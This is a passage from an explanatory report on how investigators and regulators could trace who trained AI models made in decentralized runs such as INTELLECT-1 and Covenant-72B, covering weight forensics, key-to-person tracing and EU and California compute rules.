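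Taps and sensors can monitor only the sites where someone has installed them. Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared computing as a separate problem, which includes confirming that nobody is hiding data centres or "large, decentralized collections of AI chips". Sales records, informants and intelligence would matter more for finding unknown sites.

The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could probably get around the three technical layers until much more research is done. Their scheme also covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The four-cloud run would qualify, but INTELLECT-1, which used at most 112 chips at a time, would not.

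An investigator can combine the evidence in a similar way without a treaty. For example, a former employee might name the developer. The investigator could then use the developer's accounts to identify four cloud providers, and the providers' bills to find the number of chip-hours. If the employee was mistaken or lying, the accounts would probably show it.

### What the finished model can show

If the developer releases the weights, anyone can examine them. The model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 100,000 entries. If this vocabulary exactly matches another model's, the developer probably copied it. A match is only weak evidence that the models share an origin, because developers often reuse tokenizers for models they train from scratch.

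The weights are better evidence. Training begins with random numbers, so two models that started separately have almost unrelated weights, while a model that someone has adapted from another usually stays close to it. One way to compare two matching blocks of weights, a and b, is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies each pair of corresponding weights and adds up the results, and the denominator adjusts for the overall size of the weights. Identical blocks score 1. Two 8,192-by-8,192 blocks of random numbers typically score within about 0.0001 of zero. A score of 0.5 would therefore be very strong evidence of a shared origin, even if extensive retraining had changed most of the weights.

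Published checkpoints can further narrow down where an anonymous model came from. Prime Intellect released copies of INTELLECT-1's weights from different stages of training. If an anonymous model resembled the copy from step 50,000 more closely than the earlier or later ones, someone had probably taken that copy and continued training it.

All of this evidence concerns the model's lineage, meaning which earlier model it came from. Lineage may point to the wrong developer, because anyone can download a public model and adapt it. INTELLECT-2, for example, would match QwQ-32B, whose developer did not run INTELLECT-2's training. The weights don't identify the hardware either, because different chips can produce practically the same weights. In a DiLoCo run, the outer step averages the nodes' work at every round, so the final file contains no separate record of what each node contributed.

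An investigator can count a model's parameters from its file but usually can't determine how many tokens it was trained on, so the file usually isn't enough to work out the size of the training run. A 70-billion-parameter model could be above or below the EU's training-compute threshold.

The website where the model appeared may be a more direct lead. A hosting company such as Hugging Face would normally have a record of the account that uploaded the model. That record could identify the uploader, who may have had nothing to do with the training.

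One proposal would link a model's weights to the hardware that trained it by having chips regularly save a checksum of the weights they were working on. Inspectors would compare these checksums with the developer's own record of the training. In a DiLoCo run, chips at different sites could log the same checksum whenever they received the same shared weights, which would link the sites to one another as well as to the model. Ansari says that the proposal still needs research, and nobody has yet shown how to carry it out both securely and efficiently.

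### Is monitoring still realistic?

Heim and Pilz argued in Transformer that the dozen or so companies that own enough chips to supply a frontier training run are few enough to watch. Transformer cautioned that reinforcement learning needs less communication between machines and might one day remove the need for large sites. The same year, INTELLECT-2 used strangers' machines for reinforcement learning, though only for the last stage of training a 32-billion-parameter model.

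The policy writer Dean Ball was more pessimistic in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written in 2024. He already considered compute thresholds a poor basis for lasting regulation. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold applies to more small developers, but a higher one misses newer models that achieve the same results with less computation. Split training also weakens any know-your-customer (KYC) rule tied to a threshold. Ball worried more about what others might do than about the leading companies.

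Ball listed what nobody yet knew, including whether a run could cross data centres owned by different companies or combine different types of chip. Both have since happened. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B used many owners' hardware, and Google combined two types of its own chips. But all these runs were far smaller than frontier runs. Ball also expected the Commerce Department to finalise its rule on identifying cloud customers, but it has not.

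The two positions are mostly about runs of different sizes, so they conflict less than they seem to. At the rate Heim and colleagues estimate, a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 360,000 H100s for 90 days, which very few companies could supply. A run at the EU's threshold would need about 6,000 for the same period, which many more organisations can buy or rent. Heim and Pilz's argument is therefore strong for frontier runs, while Ball's concern becomes more serious as the frontier moves further past a fixed threshold.

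Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance whom Ansari cites, rejects the whole approach. He sees AI as just distributed computing, so regulating it would mean regulating computing in general, which he considers unrealistic. His objection is strong against any scheme that tries to cover volunteers' graphics cards, but weaker against tracking the most advanced chips, which are expensive, specialised and made in a few factories, and whose export the US government already controls.

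Rahman also worries that developers could arrange their hardware to avoid registration and monitoring, and recommends countermeasures such as chip tracking, whistleblowing and forensic accounting.

How long it takes to build monitoring features into chips may matter as much as whether it is feasible. Ansari cites an estimate that this would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of those chips to be in use. In the meantime, chip-making could spread to more countries and companies, and the new features would not help trace runs on chips already sold.

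## Who trained a model that many parties trained together?

Even with every record of a shared training run, an investigator might be unable to identify one group as the trainer, because several groups each did part of the work. The table shows who did each job for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B.

| Job | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the run | Prime Intellect, with people from three other companies | Covenant AI, with researchers from Mila, an institute in Montreal |
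| Writing the software | Prime Intellect | Covenant AI and its partners, on top of Bittensor's blockchain |
| Choosing the data | Prime Intellect and its partners | Covenant AI and its partners |
| Supplying the chips | 30 approved contributors | Holders of at least 70 peer IDs |
| Checking updates | No separate validators, because contributors needed approval to join | Validators using the Gauntlet system |
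| Releasing the weights | Prime Intellect | Covenant AI |

Some of INTELLECT-1's partners contributed in several ways. Of the 12 people who signed the report by Jaghouar and colleagues, seven worked at Prime Intellect, three at Arcee AI, and one each at Hugging Face and Together AI. Arcee AI also donated computing power and supplied the tools for the final stage, in which the team fine-tuned the model and merged different versions of it. Two collections assembled at Hugging Face made up 65% of the text in the main phase of training. Arcee AI and Hugging Face probably shaped the model more than a contributor who only lent a server.

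Covenant-72B's peers had even less say. Anyone could join the run, but a small team steered it. According to Lidin and colleagues, the organisers prepared the text in advance, and the system assigned each peer its portion. The organisers also changed the settings during the run. They held the inner learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, constant for 13,500 steps when too few peers took part, so that the run could last longer. Later, when progress stalled, they cut the size of the outer step from 1 to 0.65.

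Renting out chips does not make a cloud company a model's developer, and a peer that runs someone else's software on assigned data is in a similar position. But the peer controls its own machine and could send a harmful update. Gauntlet limited this risk by rescaling updates so that an unusually large one could not dominate a round. A round had 16.9 contributors on average, so each supplied about 6% of the combined update. If someone planted a flaw in the model, an investigator would need to know who ran the peer responsible.

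### From a key to a person

Covenant-72B's peers were identified by cryptographic keys. A Bittensor operator normally has two pairs of secret and public keys, a "hotkey" for signing work and a "coldkey" for holding tokens. One coldkey can own many hotkeys, so an investigator who finds the same coldkey behind five peers has good reason to think they had one owner.

To get from a peer to a person, the investigator would:

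1. Find out which hotkey held the peer's ID in the relevant round, since an ID can pass to a new owner.
2. Look up the coldkey that owned that hotkey.
3. Follow the reward tokens from the coldkey to an exchange, and obtain the customer's name from the exchange.
4. Compare that name with the account details and network addresses behind the peer's storage at Cloudflare.

The third step has a precedent in *United States v. Gratkowski*, a 2020 federal appeals court decision. Agents were investigating a website that sold child sexual abuse material for bitcoin. They used a blockchain analysis service to identify a group of addresses that the site controlled, then subpoenaed the exchange Coinbase for information on customers who had paid those addresses. One of the customers was Gratkowski, and the agents obtained a warrant, searched his house and found the material. The court held that he had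 no reasonable expectation of privacy in the public blockchain or in Coinbase's records of his transactions.

The exchange gave the agents a name, but they still needed the search to confirm what he had done. In a training run, the person who cashed in the tokens may not have operated the chips, because an account can belong to a company or to a friend who sells tokens for someone else.

Finding the secret key is stronger evidence. In 2022, US investigators decrypted a file in Ilya Lichtenstein's cloud storage that listed about 2,000 cryptocurrency addresses and their secret keys. The keys controlled bitcoin stolen from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016, and Lichtenstein later pleaded guilty to laundering it. An investigator who found a hotkey's secret key on a seized server could test it by signing a message and checking the signature against the public key on Bittensor. Even if the signature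 matched, someone might have copied, sold or stolen the key since the run.

Network addresses are weaker evidence. They usually identify an internet connection, which several people may share, or a rented server, whose owner then has to identify the customer.

### Volunteers

INTELLECT-1's contributors donated their computing power, so an investigator has no reward payments to trace to an exchange. The investigator would have to rely on Prime Intellect's correspondence, the membership list of the private network, and the online handles in the report's acknowledgements. If a handle belongs to a social media account, the platform may have an e-mail address or phone number for it.

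An unpaid contributor also has less reason to keep using the same key. A paid contributor has to keep the key that controls the money, and may use it for years. A volunteer may have no use for their key after the run, so an investigator has fewer chances to connect it with anything else. But volunteers often want credit, and one who posts about having helped to train a model publicly links themselves to it, although the claim could be false.

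The volunteer may not own the hardware. If a student lends a university's server, the network address leads to the university, which would have to check its own logs to find out who was using the machine.

### Who is responsible under EU law?

The EU's AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", meaning a person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, not the supplier of the chips. The European Commission's July guidelines (2025) cover joint projects. If different people or organisations develop a model for a collaboration or consortium, which then puts it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it might be the collaboration or consortium itself. The Commission would decide case by case.

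An EU regulator would probably hold Prime Intellect responsible for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant AI responsible for Covenant-72B. Each organised its training run and published the weights, and uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU counts as putting it on the market. Anyone could join the Covenant-72B run, but that makes little difference. The regulator could determine who was responsible for either model without identifying every contributor.

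The duties depend on how much compute the model took to train. Models that can generate language generally fall under these rules if their training used more than 10²³ FLOP. Covenant-72B is above that level and INTELLECT-1 is below it. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

Between those two levels, an exemption for open models could make tracing harder. Model providers normally have to keep technical documentation that covers the computing resources used in training, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They are exempt if they release the model under a free and open-source licence, make its weights and design public, and do not charge for it. Covenant AI released Covenant-72B under such a licence, so it may not have to keep this documentation. It would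 still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

It is less clear whether Covenant AI earned money from the model in the relevant sense. The weights are free to download, but the project was tied to tokens that people buy and sell. None of the Commission's four examples of charging for a model involves tokens.

The rules are harder to apply to a group that trains a model with no coordinator. The Commission gives no test for when a loose group of peers counts as a collaboration, or for which members would have to answer a letter. If one peer uploads the shared weights under its own name but did only a small part of the training, it is also unclear whether that peer "develops" the model. A purely hobby project might fall outside the rules, because they cover only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

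Under the guidelines, if a European company builds a product on such a model, the original developer remains the model provider and keeps the duties unless it has clearly excluded the EU market. This rule works badly if nobody can identify the original developer.

### Adding up the computation

The European Commission counts all the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, regardless of who supplies the chips. When a developer averages or merges several sets of weights, the computation used to produce each set counts, so the total for a DiLoCo run includes every node's computation.

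Model providers can estimate total training compute either from chip-hours or from the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The coordinator of an open run may not know what hardware every peer had, but it knows the model's size and the number of training tokens, so it can use the second method to report a total without identifying any contributor. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in the estimate.

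In INTELLECT-1's final stage, the team ran 16 rounds of fine-tuning, each on up to 3.3 billion tokens. This took at most about 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 5% of the main run. Under the Commission's rules, the computation used to train every version merged into the final model would count. The team also used outputs from Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model from Meta, to improve its own. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the Commission does not count the training of a model used in this way. If it did, INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, would be above the systemic-risk threshold.

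The Commission does not directly say whether rejected work counts. In Covenant-72B, about 31% of submissions were rejected. There is a good case for leaving such work out, because updates that never changed the weights did not contribute to the model in any obvious way. But when a developer generates private training examples and keeps only the best, the Commission also counts the computation behind the discarded ones, and competition among peers to have their updates selected looks somewhat similar. If an open run accepted updates worth 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and rejected the same share as Covenant-72B, counting the rejected work would raise its total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and push it over the threshold.

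Open runs also make it hard to estimate the total in advance, which the Commission expects model providers to do. It reasons that large training runs require planning and that developers allocate the chips beforehand. In their open run, however, Jaghouar and colleagues chose a training schedule that let them adjust the number of tokens to the computing power that people donated. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep tracking the total and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass the threshold. This rule can work for an open run if somebody is responsible for tracking the total.

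The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

### Who is a developer in California?

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025), defines developers by training rather than release. A "frontier developer" is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the law's threshold (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). That threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) notes that it includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

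No published internet run has come near this threshold, so the law does not yet apply to them. Suppose that 2,000 equal peers used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. Each peer would have used 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold, so no peer would be a frontier developer. The coordinator initiated the training, but the definition doesn't make clear whether it also "used" chips that belonged to other people. A company that rents chips from a cloud surely uses them. A coordinator that directs strangers' machines is similar, but it neither controls the chips nor pays for them in the ordinary way. If a court decided that only the peers had used the chips, the run would have no frontier developer.

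If nobody coordinated the run, the person who started it might still have "initiated the training". If that person did not, the answer would depend largely on whether the peers together could count as one "person".

The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year (DLA Piper, 2025). ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines an affiliate as a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. Independent contributors would not normally be affiliates, so even a community training run above 10²⁶ FLOP would probably have no large frontier developer.

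The law does account for one feature of split training, which is that every node receives the weights. Making a model available to others normally counts as deploying it. But the law's text, as posted on the legal website Counsel Stack, makes an exception when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and this should cover sending weights to peers during training.

The definitions may change. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on updating them by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department has to consider what a person can determine before starting to train a model, which for an open run depends partly on how many people join.

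### Could a run have nobody in charge?

Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer network might have "no obvious point of accountability". They distinguish two kinds of centralisation, one in which all the updates pass through a single server and another in which an organisation assigns the work and monitors the machines. A run could in principle have neither, with peers admitting newcomers, checking each other's work and combining the updates themselves. If the finished model also ran on such a network, governments might have nobody they could order to switch it off.

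So far, every published training run has had an organiser that investigators could find. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading companies in the field had raised about $145 million from investors. A company with investors has directors, a bank account and usually an office. Prime Intellect and Covenant AI also released their models under their own names.

These two positions are compatible, because the warning is about networks that do not exist yet. It is harder to say whether starting a run would be enough to make someone responsible for it. Somebody has to design the first version of the model, write the software and choose the data. But if the peers could change all of these by voting, the founders might leave long before the model was finished, and it might be quite different from the one they planned.

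Some people in the field see the lack of a controlling organisation as an advantage. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that centralised AI development creates points of control that someone could capture or misuse. Kryś and colleagues also see shared ownership as a possible protection against concentrated power. Supporters of decentralised training want to remove any one party's power to change or stop a run, but a regulator wants somebody who has that power and can be made to use it.

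### After Covenant AI left

Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor in April 2026 shows that responsibility can quickly become confused even when everyone's name is known. A dispute between Sam Dare of Covenant AI and Jacob Steeves of Bittensor led to the split. The two had earlier worked together and co-authored the 2025 paper that introduced Gauntlet.

Steeves answered the next day, The Block reported in *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He denied that he could suspend payments to Covenant AI's projects and said he had no more power than any other token holder. He had sold some of his tokens in those projects because, he said, they were not running. Such sales automatically reduce the payments. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts in a chat channel. He did not respond to Dare's claim that Steeves effectively controlled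 the three-person group that approves upgrades to the network.

Two of the people who knew the system best therefore disagreed about who was in charge of it. An investigator would have to find out who had been able to approve upgrades or stop payments, because the project's own description would not settle the matter.

Covenant-72B had run on Subnet 3, one of the separate projects within Bittensor. *Teutonic Is Live*, an article on the community news site TAO Daily, describes how Steeves took over the subnet and rebuilt it within four days under the name Teutonic, with a new mechanism and the aim of training a trillion-parameter model. He had predicted that the split would lead to subnets that run "headless", according to The Block, and proposed letting investors move their support to a different team or software agent. That would make it easier to replace the people in charge of a project.

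Dare said that Covenant AI would continue its work elsewhere. Some engineers connected with its training network have since moved towards a rival project, according to that project's own newsletter, OpenAgents' *OAPN #3*. The people who could explain how Covenant-72B was trained may therefore be spread over several organisations.

Leaving Bittensor should not change Covenant AI's position under EU law, because Covenant AI released the model. If the company closed, its position would be less clear, since none of the European Commission's examples covers a model provider that no longer exists. Someone else who trained Covenant-72B further would normally become the provider of the modified model only if they used more than a third of the original computation (about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP). The new provider's documentation would then have to cover only the changes.

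Taking over Subnet 3 would not by itself make Steeves responsible for Covenant-72B. But the old and new projects share a subnet number on the same blockchain, so an investigator would have to check each entry's date to know which project it belonged to.
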